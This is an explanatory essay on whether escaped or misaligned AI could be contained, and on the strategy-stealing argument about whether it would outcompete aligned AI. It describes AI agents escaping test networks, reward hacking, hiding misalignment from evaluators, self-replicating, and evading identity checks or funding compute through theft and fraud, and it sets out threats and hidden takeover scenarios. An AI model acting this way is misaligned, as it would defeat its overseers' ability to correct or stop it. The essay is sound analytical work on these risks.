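# Whether out-of-control AI could be defended against, and whether misaligned AI would outcompete aligned AI

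## What an out-of-control AI is, and what defending against one means

An out-of-control AI is a system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that those people cannot currently correct or stop. It is also called "uncontrolled AI" or "rogue AI". The system might have copied itself onto machines its developer does not own, or it might still run in the developer's own data centre but no longer follow instructions.

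Defenders would have to notice such a system, keep it from spreading or acting further (containment) and, where they can, remove it. If removal fails, they would have to keep pace with it, perhaps for years. If AI systems surpass people at hacking, planning or research, people could hardly do this alone, and other AI systems that do what their overseers want would have to do much of the work. Defenders most want to avoid takeover, the point at which AI systems hold so much power that humans can no longer reverse the systems' decisions.

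### Misaligned and out of control are different conditions

An aligned AI reliably tries to do what its legitimate overseers want, while a misaligned AI pursues aims they do not want. Both terms describe what an AI is trying to do, not whether anyone can stop it.

Suppose a company trains a programming assistant by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. Training may leave the assistant with the aim of passing tests by any means, including writing code that does nothing useful. It is then misaligned, but it runs on the company's machines, a monitor reads its output, and engineers can quickly retrain it or switch it off. If it also accepts correction and shutdown, researchers call it corrigible. However, the engineers may not know that it is misaligned or what harm it could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities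 evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, because such a model may understate its harmful capabilities or conceal its misalignment.

Suppose a developer gives a hacking test on a closed network to an AI agent, a system that carries out long series of actions by itself, and asks for the highest possible score. The agent finds a security hole, escapes the network, and breaks into another company's server to look for the scoring program. It is still working on its assigned task, as were AI agents that escaped during tests in 2026, but nobody wanted it to enter that server, and nobody can stop it until someone notices.

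This second agent could be called misaligned, since it plainly did not fully do what its overseers wanted. For defenders, it is more useful to distinguish agents by what they do next. An agent pursuing only a test score has little reason to hide or resist once the test is over, but one with lasting aims of its own does, and it may prepare for defenders to search for it.

The main published definitions leave out motive. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. It defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for such an event. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* by Somani, Friedman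 and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment as only one of several possible sources.

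The definitions differ more on how serious the situation must be. The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts compiles for governments, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". If an agent escaped and its developer shut it down three days later, it would count as a rogue AI under Vermeer's definition but would probably not meet the report's stricter test. Read loosely, "loss of control" also covers very small events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a case of it.

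*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts cases by severity (how many people the event harms, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events whose harm falls below the level of national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control does severe damage that people can still contain, with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control does permanent damage of the gravest kind. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Defending against an AI that has already escaped is useful only if people can still regain control. If they can't, their only remaining protection is whatever they built beforehand to limit what an AI could attack.

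### Weights, copies and compute

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Like any computer file, they can be stored on more than one machine at once. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

The hardware is the scarcer part. Training and running a model require compute, which means specialised chips and time on them. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, but only has to be done once. Running one copy takes far less, so an organisation with enough compute to train a model can usually run a great many copies afterwards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, puts the number at hundreds of thousands, all working without a break and possibly all inside one company.

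Because of these facts, shutting down one copy of an uncontrolled AI does not stop the others. An AI that can set up working copies of itself on more machines without human help, which researchers call self-replication, could survive any search that misses even one copy with hardware to run on. But a copy of the weights on a disk does nothing without suitable hardware. Every running copy needs chips and electricity, and their owners can notice that they are in use.

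An open-weight model does not have to escape, because its developer publishes the weights and anyone may download, modify and run them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for releasing such models in tiers according to demonstrated safety, says they catch up with the capabilities of closed systems within a few months. Release is irreversible in practice. Bengio notes that a developer can repair a closed system when someone discovers a weakness, whereas copies of an open one stay as they are. Users can also remove the safeguards fairly easily, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard an open-weight model. Publication also helps defenders, who can download the same models.

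### Preventing disaster and keeping the larger share

People who argue about "good" and "bad" AI often conflate two questions: whether defenders can prevent irreversible harm, and whether misaligned systems would hold a growing share of power over the years.

Whether misaligned AI gains a larger share of resources depends on relative growth rates. Let r be the starting resources of misaligned systems divided by those of everyone else. If the misaligned side grows by a fraction m each year and the rest by a fraction a, the ratio after t years is r × ((1 + m)/(1 + a))^t. Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned systems start with 1 per cent of all resources and grow by 30 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 20 per cent. They catch up after about 57 years. If they start with 10 per cent, they need about 27 years. If they start with 1 per cent but double every year, they need about nine.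 If both sides grow at the same rate, the misaligned share never rises, which is why the strategy-stealing assumption matters so much. This is the assumption that any way of gaining influence open to a misaligned AI has an analogue open to equally resourced humans.

This arithmetic does not protect against a single lethal attack. Bengio's example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. He argues that states have rarely used such weapons in war mainly because a pathogen could also harm the people who released it, and that an AI intent on eliminating humanity would not be deterred by that risk. A side with 1 per cent of the resources could therefore cause great destruction without winning anything. An AI that depended on human workers for its electricity and chips would perish along with them, which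 gives most misaligned systems a reason not to launch such an attack. They have less reason to avoid making threats or launching attacks that would leave some people alive.

An AI also doesn't need good odds to attempt an attack. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) argue that an AI which expects its developer to delete or replace it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may also overestimate its chances, or want something much less than control of the world. This argument is about possible systems and isn't based on experiments, but it does show that having far stronger defenders isn't enough to rule out an attack.

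AI systems can also gain power without any attack. Companies and ministries might hand over one decision after another because AI systems decide faster and more cheaply, and some of these systems might quietly favour their own aims. People would authorise each transfer, so even a perfect defence against hacking, pathogens and armed drones would not stop this.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, losing control of an AI system is different from losing control of what people care about, such as the food supply. People can lose control of the things they care about through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of anything. The paper also reviews Bales's account of three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems could dominate people by exercising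 power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they need, or disenfranchise them by taking the main part in deciding the future. A small group of hostile systems could incapacitate people without dominating them, and AI systems could disenfranchise people without any hostility that anyone would recognise.

A defender could therefore succeed at preventing disaster but not at keeping misaligned AI from outcompeting aligned AI, or the reverse. Strong protection of hospitals, power grids and laboratories may prevent disaster while misaligned systems keep gaining market share. Aligned systems may hold 99 per cent of all compute and still fail to stop one release of a pathogen.

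### Where the contest might begin

How much an uncontrolled AI holds on its first day depends on where it is.

**Copies on outside machines.** The AI, or a thief, has moved the weights out of the developer's data centre onto rented or hacked computers. The AI controls almost none of the world's resources and has no lawful income. It has to find chips, pay for them or steal them, and stay hidden. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise, set after such copies have multiplied, that RAND staff ran four times with different players. The participants played members of the US National Security Council and first faced a massive cyberattack that the government struggled to attribute. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives were behind it and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide.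 Because the designers wrote that spread into the scenario, the exercise helps show how officials might respond but gives no evidence that agents could spread that far from such a small start.

**An AI inside its developer's data centres.** Such a system doesn't need to escape to be powerful. If the hundreds of thousands of copies that Bengio describes are doing the company's research, the AI may already direct a good part of the compute of one of the world's leading developers. It may also work alongside the people and programs that are supposed to monitor it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of safety and oversight work. The AI's resources may be very large, but the company still owns the data centres and can cut the power if somebody there realises in time that it should.

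An out-of-control AI could be one that is widely deployed and that institutions trust. In the slower of the two takeover scenarios that otto.barten and Martin set out, AI systems become deeply embedded in the economy, and perhaps in government and the armed forces, while concealing their aims. They gain control over factories and other physical resources, and strike only when they are well entrenched. By then they could control most of the resources there are. Humans could also lose control without a strike or even a plan. *Signals in the Noise* describes a loss of control that accumulates through drift, dependency and the displacement of people from the systems that run collective life. Humans might still legally own all the machines but be unable in practice to switch them off, since hospitals, banks and supply chains would stop as well.

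An estimate of the chances of defence means little unless it is tied to one of these positions. Vermeer, for instance, considers only an AI that threatens catastrophe and is, or soon will be, distributed around the globe. He assumes that it may be highly integrated with key systems and able to survive without human maintainers, which would make it far more entrenched than a few stray copies on rented servers.

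### The optimistic and the pessimistic position

The best-known optimistic answer comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, and otto.barten and Martin refer to it in its usual short form, that the "good AI" will stop the "bad AI". Bengio, who rejects the argument, describes a common version of it in which everyone has an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human expert at nearly any intellectual task. Because there are more good people than bad ones, the argument goes, there will also be more good systems than bad ones if each system acts as its owner wishes. The good systems will have more compute and money behind them, and the larger side will win. Police forces and computer security firms already work in roughly this way, since they can do their jobs without every citizen being honest, as long as enough honest people have enough equipment.

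Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, gave a pessimistic answer in 2022. Out-of-control systems, he argued, would have advantages that good systems lack:

- They can steal resources.
- They can manipulate people and institutions with lies and disinformation.
- They can cause wars, pandemics, blackouts and famines, or release "gray goo", hypothetical tiny machines that copy themselves without limit.
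- They do not have to coordinate among many human actors who hold different beliefs and want different things.

LeCun's claim is mainly about how many systems and how much equipment each side has. Byrnes's list is about what each side can do with the same amount, so the two men could agree on every figure for compute and money and still expect opposite results. Byrnes also argues that unless people first learn how to steer an AGI's motivation and keep it under control, there may be a period when no good AGI exists to stop an out-of-control one.

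## The argument that a well-resourced majority can match a misaligned minority

The strategy-stealing argument is a more exact version of LeCun's claim that the larger side will win. According to this argument, a group with most of the world's resources can keep its share against a small group of misaligned systems, because any plan that works for the small group would also work for the large one. The name and part of the logic come from the mathematics of board games.

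### Strategy-stealing in board games

In the 1940s the mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win at Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. His proof starts by assuming that the second player can always win.

Suppose the second player in Hex had a strategy that always wins. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if they were the second player. If the strategy calls for a move where the ignored stone already is, the first player places a stone on any free point and ignores that one instead. An extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex, so the first player would win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. Because Hex can't end in a tie, one player must be able to force a win, and it must be the first.

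The proof works only if the game is symmetric, meaning both players have the same moves with the same results, and an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. Chess fails the second condition because in some positions the player to move would rather pass. Modern Go fails the first because the second player usually receives points to compensate for starting late. Tic-tac-toe meets both conditions but can end in a tie, so the proof shows only that the first player can avoid losing.

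The first player in this argument uses a strategy that the second player could have used, rather than watching the opponent and copying their moves. The proof does not show what that strategy is. Copying moves often fails. For example, a Go player who mirrors every move loses to an opponent who knows how to exploit this, such as by fighting for the centre of the board.

### Taylor's theorem about coalitions

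Unlike Hex, competition for influence over the future has many players, who act at the same time and end up with larger or smaller shares. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proved two theorems about such contests in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*.

In a unit-sum game, each of n players submits an action. These actions and an unknown fact X about the environment determine each player's share of the total. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares, so that a player's identity makes no difference. Players can form coalitions, and a coalition's policy is a probability distribution over its members' combined actions.

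Let k be any whole number above 1. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows the other players' policies, then it has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X is.

For a majority of 99 per cent, k is 100. In a game with 1,000 players, 10 belong to the minority. The other 990 split into 99 groups of ten, and each group draws its actions independently from the same distribution that the minority uses. Because the game is symmetric, all 100 groups have the same expected share, so the minority's expected share is 1 per cent and the majority's is 99 per cent.

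Taylor noticed that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a large coalition might not be able to keep a common secret. Her proof doesn't require a common secret, because members of the majority have to coordinate only within their own groups of ten, just as the minority does.

The theorem guarantees large majorities almost exactly their proportional share, and small majorities slightly less. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and everyone who chose the more popular colour pays 1 into a pot that the others divide equally. Two of the players form a coalition and choose one red and one blue. The other three do best by splitting as well, say two blue and one red. The three players on blue then pay 1 each, and the two on red receive 1.5 each, so the coalition of two gains 0.5 in total at the expense of the other three. If everyone starts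 with 1, the three players end up with 2.5 out of 5. They are 60 per cent of the players but hold only half of the total, which is all the theorem guarantees for k = 2. The shortfall is tiny for large majorities. A coalition with 98.5 per cent of the players is guaranteed 65/66 of the total, or about 98.48 per cent.

Taylor's other theorem shows that a majority can sometimes do far better. Suppose every player names a number from 1 to 100, and the players who named the most popular number share everything. A majority coalition can secretly pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Each outsider then has a one in a hundred chance of guessing the number. Whatever strategy they use, the outsiders together can expect at most 1 per cent of the total, even if they make up 49 per cent of the players.

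These results concern expected shares. An expected 1 per cent can mean a secure hundredth of everything or a one-in-a-hundred chance of taking it all, and these are very different prospects for the people who live through the contest. Taylor also warned that real strategies depend on circumstances such as an agent's location. To copy another agent, one would have to infer from its behaviour a general method for turning circumstances into a plan for gaining resources, and she did not know how to do that.

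### Ninety-nine groups against one

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, applied the theorem to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans can form 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and humans together keep 99 per cent.

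The argument depends on that "if", which Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. In his version, the humans' analogous strategy must capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the long-run future. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can plan for that from the start, while humans have to collect money, compute and allies that will still be useful once they have decided what they want.

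The assumption is easy to believe for ordinary ways of gaining resources. If a misaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and pay the profits into a different account. The assumption also holds for some strategies that rely on allies. A misaligned AI might work only with agents that share its aims, but humans can do the same and have more potential partners. The assumption holds less clearly where rules favour particular aims. In a parliament with obscure procedures, for example, one faction may have a manoeuvre that no other faction can use. To match it, the others would have to set up a different parliament.

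Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory and AI risk, objected in the discussion below the essay that an aligned AI might be unable to observe or understand its rival's plan. Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI running whatever procedure the misaligned AI had used to find its plan, and so arriving at an equally good plan of its own without observing anything, as Nash's first player does. In this version of the argument, the majority doesn't need to know the minority's policy, as it does in Taylor's, but aligned AI has to be just as good at planning as misaligned AI. Wei Dai doubted that an AI that defers to its users could plan as well.

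Christiano considered the assumption plausible enough to serve as a default, but he did not claim to have proved it. He listed eleven ways it could fail.

### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano thought the most likely and most important way for this argument to fail is that nobody learns to align AI. If every very capable AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips, but nobody else could use that strategy. Humans might own 99 per cent of the chips and still have nothing useful to run on them.

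A milder version of this failure affects institutions as well as machines. It is easier to set up a company that maximises profit than one that improves its customers' lives, because profit is easy to check. Aims that are easy to check may therefore gain ground even without AI. The 99 per cent could also shrink without any contest if people chose to hand their resources to a misaligned AI. In the discussion below his essay, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people doing this because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

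Christiano also listed value drift between generations, which he regarded as the main way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the twenty-first century had almost no way to bring them about, however rich he was. Christiano worried little about this, partly because people today owe their own values to earlier drift of this kind.

Three of the failures arise because people are easy to hurt and to influence. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and humans can't make the same threat in return because a plague wouldn't harm the AI. Machines may be vulnerable too, since they depend on power stations and chip factories. But an aligned AI has an added weakness because it needs living people to tell it what they want. Christiano thought that, in the extreme case, people could go into some kind of storage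 and have their AI systems revive them later, though he doubted this would ever be necessary.

Someone can redirect an AI that does whatever its owner wants by changing the owner's mind, without having to kill the owner. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but most would find that harder to bear than physical isolation, so Christiano thought that easy manipulation could become a very large liability. Some aims may also be easier to argue for than others. As long as human opinion matters, whoever holds such aims has an advantage that others can't buy.

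#### Threats and reckless gambles

Taylor's theorem assumes that the shares add up to 1 whatever anyone does. In the real world, an agent can shrink the total, or threaten to. Lukas Finnveden pointed this out in a comment on Christiano's essay and added that the outcome of such threats is hard to predict.

Suppose 1 per cent of agents can credibly threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. Without the threat, the majority would keep 99 per cent if the two sides failed to agree, and the minority would keep 1. The threat means both would end up with nothing, so the majority's larger holdings no longer strengthen its position. A standard model of bargaining, also due to Nash, picks the division that maximises the product of what the two sides gain over having no agreement. If both would otherwise have nothing, that means maximising x × (1 − x), where x is one side's share, which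 gives an even split.

Whether the majority should concede depends largely on how credible the threat is. If it refuses, it keeps 99 per cent if the minority does not carry out the threat, and loses everything if it does. If p is the probability that the minority carries it out, refusing is worth 0.99 × (1 − p), which is better than a certain half when p is below about 49 per cent. An AI that wants resources for itself would lose its own share by carrying out the threat, so the majority has some reason to doubt it. If the majority concedes, other small groups may try the same thing. Christiano had no firm view of how serious this problem is, but he could imagine it being a big one.

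Risks that nobody intends as a threat can also favour small groups. Suppose an action gives whoever takes it one more percentage point of the future but has a 2 per cent chance of destroying everything. It would raise the expected share of an AI with 1 per cent of the future to 1.96 per cent, but lower that of a united human majority with 99 per cent to 98 per cent. If the majority instead consisted of 99 separate groups that each copied the AI, and the risks were independent, the chance that anything survived would fall to about 13 per cent.

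Christiano nevertheless considered recklessness a minor problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Wei Dai replied that some people do want everyone dead, for instance to end all suffering, and could build an AI with that aim. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants an empty universe has this kind of advantage.

#### Coordination and spending

Ninety-nine human groups might work together less well than a single AI, or than several misaligned AI systems whose aims are simple enough to merge. Christiano did not expect this to matter much, since people who all want flexible influence can gather resources together and decide later how to divide them.

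Humans also want things besides influence over the distant future, such as food, children and holidays. Suppose the AI spends its 1 unit of resources entirely on future influence, while humans spend a tenth of their 99 units on it. The AI's share of that influence is then 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. If humans spent half, the AI would have about 2 per cent. If they spent only a hundredth, it would have slightly more than half.

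Christiano described this as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic logic intact and that a majority could partly reverse by taxing those who save. This is true if people decide once how much to set aside. But if they consume most of their income every year while the AI reinvests all of its own, the AI's wealth grows faster and it ends up with nearly everything. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes the same outcome for two investment firms that grow at different rates.

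People may also refuse to gain influence by lying, stealing or endangering bystanders, methods that Byrnes listed as advantages of an out-of-control AI. If these scruples are strong, copying fails, and the majority has to stop anyone who doesn't share them. Wei Dai suggested that a misaligned AI might even choose a method, such as running programs that suffer, because its opponents could not bear to copy it. Christiano was not sure that this is possible.

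His list also includes the possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside computer simulations, and that some of humanity's influence lies in how those simulations turn out. He saw no obvious way for this to break the assumption, and gave it little attention.

Finnveden's comment helps explain several of the failures on this list. Some aims are easier than others to build into an AI, write into an institution's rules, argue for or agree on. Human aims are complicated and partly unknown, which makes them harder to serve in all of these ways. Some of the disadvantages might therefore appear together.

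### Striking first

Critics often object that a majority can't usefully copy a first strike. If a misaligned AI plans to kill or disable everyone else in one blow, its victims will learn of the plan too late to adopt it, even if they own 99 per cent of the world's resources before the attack.

The strategy-stealing assumption requires only that human groups have an equally good strategy available from the start, not that they watch the AI and imitate it, as part of this objection supposes. They do have such a strategy, since they could strike first themselves. But for the symmetry to hold, each of the 99 human groups would have to prepare in secret to eliminate all the others, and the AI would then have one chance in a hundred of being the quickest. No sane majority would want to live in such a world. If the AI prepares to strike and the human groups don't, the symmetry is gone and the AI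 is certain to move first.

One possible reply is that a majority can stop a minority without having to copy it. With 99 per cent of the resources, humans can search for misaligned systems, shut them down, forbid dangerous equipment and defend the things an attacker would need to hit. Similarly, in Taylor's abstract number-guessing game, a majority that acts together takes nearly everything.

This argument works well against an AI that people know about and whose weapons they can resist. It is much weaker against an AI that hides until it is ready, because the majority can't stop something it hasn't noticed. It is also weaker if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. The theorem describes a single round in which everyone moves at once, so nobody can strike first. Reasoning about shares of resources alone therefore can't settle either the objection or the reply.

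### An AI that serves some goals better than others

A majority could also lose influence to its own aligned systems. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, describes how this could happen. It treats the strategy-stealing assumption as a property of a single AI or training method, regardless of what other systems exist.

His definition starts with a measure of how well an AI serves a given goal. The measure ranks all the actions the AI could take from best to worst by that goal, then finds the fraction q for which a random pick from the top q of the ranking does as well as the AI. The AI's optimisation power for the goal is −log2 q, in bits. An AI that does as well as a random pick from the top 1/1,024 of actions has 10 bits, while one that does only as well as a random pick from the top eighth has 3.

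A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the AI systems it produces have roughly the same number of bits for every goal in some set, so that the standard deviation across the goals is small. The set should contain the goals people might want AI to pursue. Ranking actions this way makes hard and easy goals comparable. Curing a disease is harder than sorting a list, but an AI can be in the top thousandth of possible performers at either. The measure also depends on how the possible actions are weighted before they are ranked, and Hubinger proposes giving more weight to simple ways of behaving. One reader suggested also correcting for the length of the description each goal needs.

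Hubinger imagines an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that sincerely tries to do whatever he asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at achieving his other goals, he might give it a great deal of power to make money without realising that those other goals will lose out over the years. Even if he did realise, he might still do it because competitors are using similar systems.

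In this story nobody has lost control of an AI in the usual sense, and the AI has no aim of its own, yet resources move steadily towards whatever is easy to measure. Hubinger states that current training methods favour such goals, but he gives no measurements to support this. The definition at least makes clear what someone would have to measure. It also makes a condition in Christiano's argument more precise. The humans' AI systems have to be as good at gaining flexible influence for people who haven't settled on their wishes as the rival's are at pursuing its fixed aim.

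### Values that care only for growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes further in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), asking whether good values would lose to worse ones even if people had solved alignment, aligning AI took no extra resources, and AI did all the work.

He distinguishes this from wasteful competition that everyone would prefer to avoid. Suppose two civilisations, one that wants happy people and one that wants paperclips, race to settle the galaxies and burn most of the resources they find to go faster. Both lose from the waste, so both would gain from an agreement to slow down, though it may be difficult to arrange.

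No such agreement is possible with an agent that has what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, meaning that it wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wants to use the galaxy for something, even for making paperclips, can't copy this without destroying what it was competing for. The locust has nothing to gain from a treaty, because it values the burning itself.

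Several questions from the audience weakened the argument. One listener said that failures of strategy-stealing could hurt bad values as easily as good ones, since a paperclip maximiser may also have scruples or fragile things to protect. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted that he could choose whichever rival made the problem look worst. Some possible set of values almost certainly has an advantage over one's own, so what matters is whether such values are likely to arise and gain power. Carlsmith thinks there is some pressure towards this, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may outcompete one that values it only as a means.

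Another listener argued that market competition rewards those who give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that it rewards those who give paying buyers what they want. If the buyers are machines that want staples, competition will reward producing staples.

How much locusts could take is also uncertain. If a settled galaxy is easy to defend, slower civilisations could keep what they reach, and the locusts' advantage would be small. A commenter on the published transcript gave perhaps an 80 per cent chance that space conflict favours the defender, and estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Nobody can yet check this personal guess about physics and engineering, and Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are on the subject.

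He himself concluded that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where values of this kind are concerned. He was uneasy about this because an authority strong enough to stop anyone from creating locusts could also become a tyranny or prevent the world from changing. The majority's ability to stop a minority resolves several difficulties in Christiano's argument, but it also brings these risks.

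Carlsmith was discussing the very long run. An AI that escapes from a data centre will not be consuming galaxies, and it will probably have goals besides growth. But he also suggests that agents which reflect less may have a competitive advantage, even when their haste is a mistake by their own standards. That could already apply to two companies deciding how carefully to test a product.

### How much failure the argument can survive

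Humans can keep most of the influence over the future even if aligned AI is worse than misaligned AI in some respects. Let f be the future influence humans gain per unit of resources, divided by what the misaligned AI gains per unit. If humans start with 99 units and the misaligned AI with 1, the misaligned AI ends up with 1/(1 + 99f) of the influence. Suppose humans devote only half of their resources to the future, safety measures make their AI systems a fifth less effective, and quarrels waste a quarter of what remains. Then f is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.3, and the misaligned AI's share rises from 1 per cent to a little over 3 per cent.

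The same losses would turn a narrow majority into a minority. If humans began with 60 per cent and the AI with 40, an f of 0.3 would leave the AI with about 69 per cent. The argument therefore holds only if humans start with a large majority and can align AI systems without giving up most of the systems' usefulness. Humans would have such a majority against an AI that escaped onto a few rented servers, but not against one that already ran much of the economy.

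Disadvantages of this sort reduce the human share by a fixed factor, so a large enough lead can offset them. But a lasting difference in growth rates eventually overcomes any lead. The argument therefore requires either that humans' resources grow about as fast as the misaligned systems' or that humans use their majority to stop those systems in time.

The argument also requires that no small group can destroy what the others hold in a surprise attack, or threaten to destroy it. If one can, the starting shares hardly matter. An AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources and an attack that nobody can block is in much the same position as one with 20 per cent, and the 99 human groups gain nothing from having the same attack.

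## How much computing power and money an uncontrolled AI could gain

An AI that has escaped onto outside machines could gain a larger share of the world's resources by getting money, buying compute, running more copies of itself, and using those copies to get more money. It could also steal the compute. The number of copies grows as long as the AI adds them faster than defenders remove them.

### Hardware for each copy

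According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a working copy of an AI needs application code and a software environment as well as the weights. It also needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights.

The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. Renting two H100s costs 5 to 8 dollars an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The smaller Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older chip that rents for 1 to 2 dollars an hour.

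The leading closed models are probably much larger, though their developers rarely publish the sizes. Suppose the weights of one take up 5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 63 of them, and the AI would need all 63 in one place with fast connections between them. Clusters like that are mostly in large data centres, whose owners can check what their chips are doing.

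An escaped AI could avoid this difficulty by spreading a smaller model instead of itself. But the smaller model might not share its aims, so the AI would have its own alignment problem.

### Getting money and spending it

Running one copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B day and night costs about 3,650 to 5,840 dollars a month at these prices. If the AI spends everything it earns on rent, the number of copies is multiplied each month by the ratio of a copy's income to its rent. For the number to double every six months, each copy has to earn about 12 per cent more than its rent. If defenders shut down a fifth of the copies every month, each copy has to earn 25 per cent more than its rent to keep the number steady, and 40 per cent more to double it in six months.

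Lawful work might not pay an uncontrolled AI very well. Any business can rent the same chips as the AI and, if the model is open-weight, run the same model. Competition between these businesses would push the price of the work down towards the cost of the chips, while the uncontrolled AI would also have to pay for false identities and middlemen. This would give it a strong reason to turn to fraud and theft, where it wouldn't have to compete with honest firms.

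People already steal computing services. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit for running public models. A thief with such a key can query somebody else's model until the owner cancels the key, but the key doesn't provide a machine on which an escaped AI could install its own weights.

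Researchers disagree about whether defenders could cut uncontrolled AI systems off from compute. Some expect it would be hard to stop the systems from stealing money but fairly easy to stop them from spending it on chips. Others reply that defenders would have to check everybody who rents an ordinary server with eight H100s. The difficulty depends heavily on the model's size. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is ample for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, but a 5-terabyte model would need eight such servers linked together, and far fewer customers rent those.

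The more pessimistic side of this dispute accepts that governments and companies could shut uncontrolled AI systems out of most of the chip supply, and that the systems' position would get worse as owners guarded newer chips more carefully. It mainly worries that the systems would still have enough compute to keep working. An illegal project run by people needs staff, who leave traces and may talk to the police, but a group of AI copies can do most of its own work. If the copies are also good at AI research, they might find ways to run on less hardware.

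Payment checks would slow an AI down but might not stop it. Banks and some other firms have to establish who their customers are, and a cloud company could do the same. In the scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, Ånestrand (2025) imagines AI systems getting round such checks with stolen identities or with help from people they have paid, deceived or threatened. The checks also work only if sellers want to catch AI customers. Ånestrand imagines a cloud company that notices a powerful AI among its customers, extracts its weights and sells access to them because reporting the AI would cost the company money.

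### How many copies the money would run

An uncontrolled AI earning 100,000 dollars a month could rent hardware for 17 to 27 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, or for roughly 70 to 140 copies of Qwen3.6-27B. It couldn't afford even one copy of the imagined 5-terabyte model, which would cost at least 115,000 to 184,000 dollars a month. Each copy can work on several tasks at once, so the AI could have somewhat more agents than copies.

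A major developer could run many more copies of a model than an uncontrolled AI could. Bengio estimated that a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model it had trained. Renting hardware for 100,000 copies of even Qwen3.5-122B-A10B would cost $365 million to $584 million a month. An uncontrolled AI with $100,000 a month to spend would have one copy for every 4,000 to 6,000 of the developer's, and the developer's model would probably be better.

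Holden Karnofsky estimated a far larger fleet of AI copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training the first AI with roughly human abilities, in about 2036, would take 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this number of copies with a world working-age population of about 5 billion.

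The number depends heavily on the second assumption. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the same hardware would run only about 30 million copies. But Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, buy more chips and find ways to use them more efficiently, which could raise the number into the billions. He concluded that AI systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them, because there could be as many AI systems as people.

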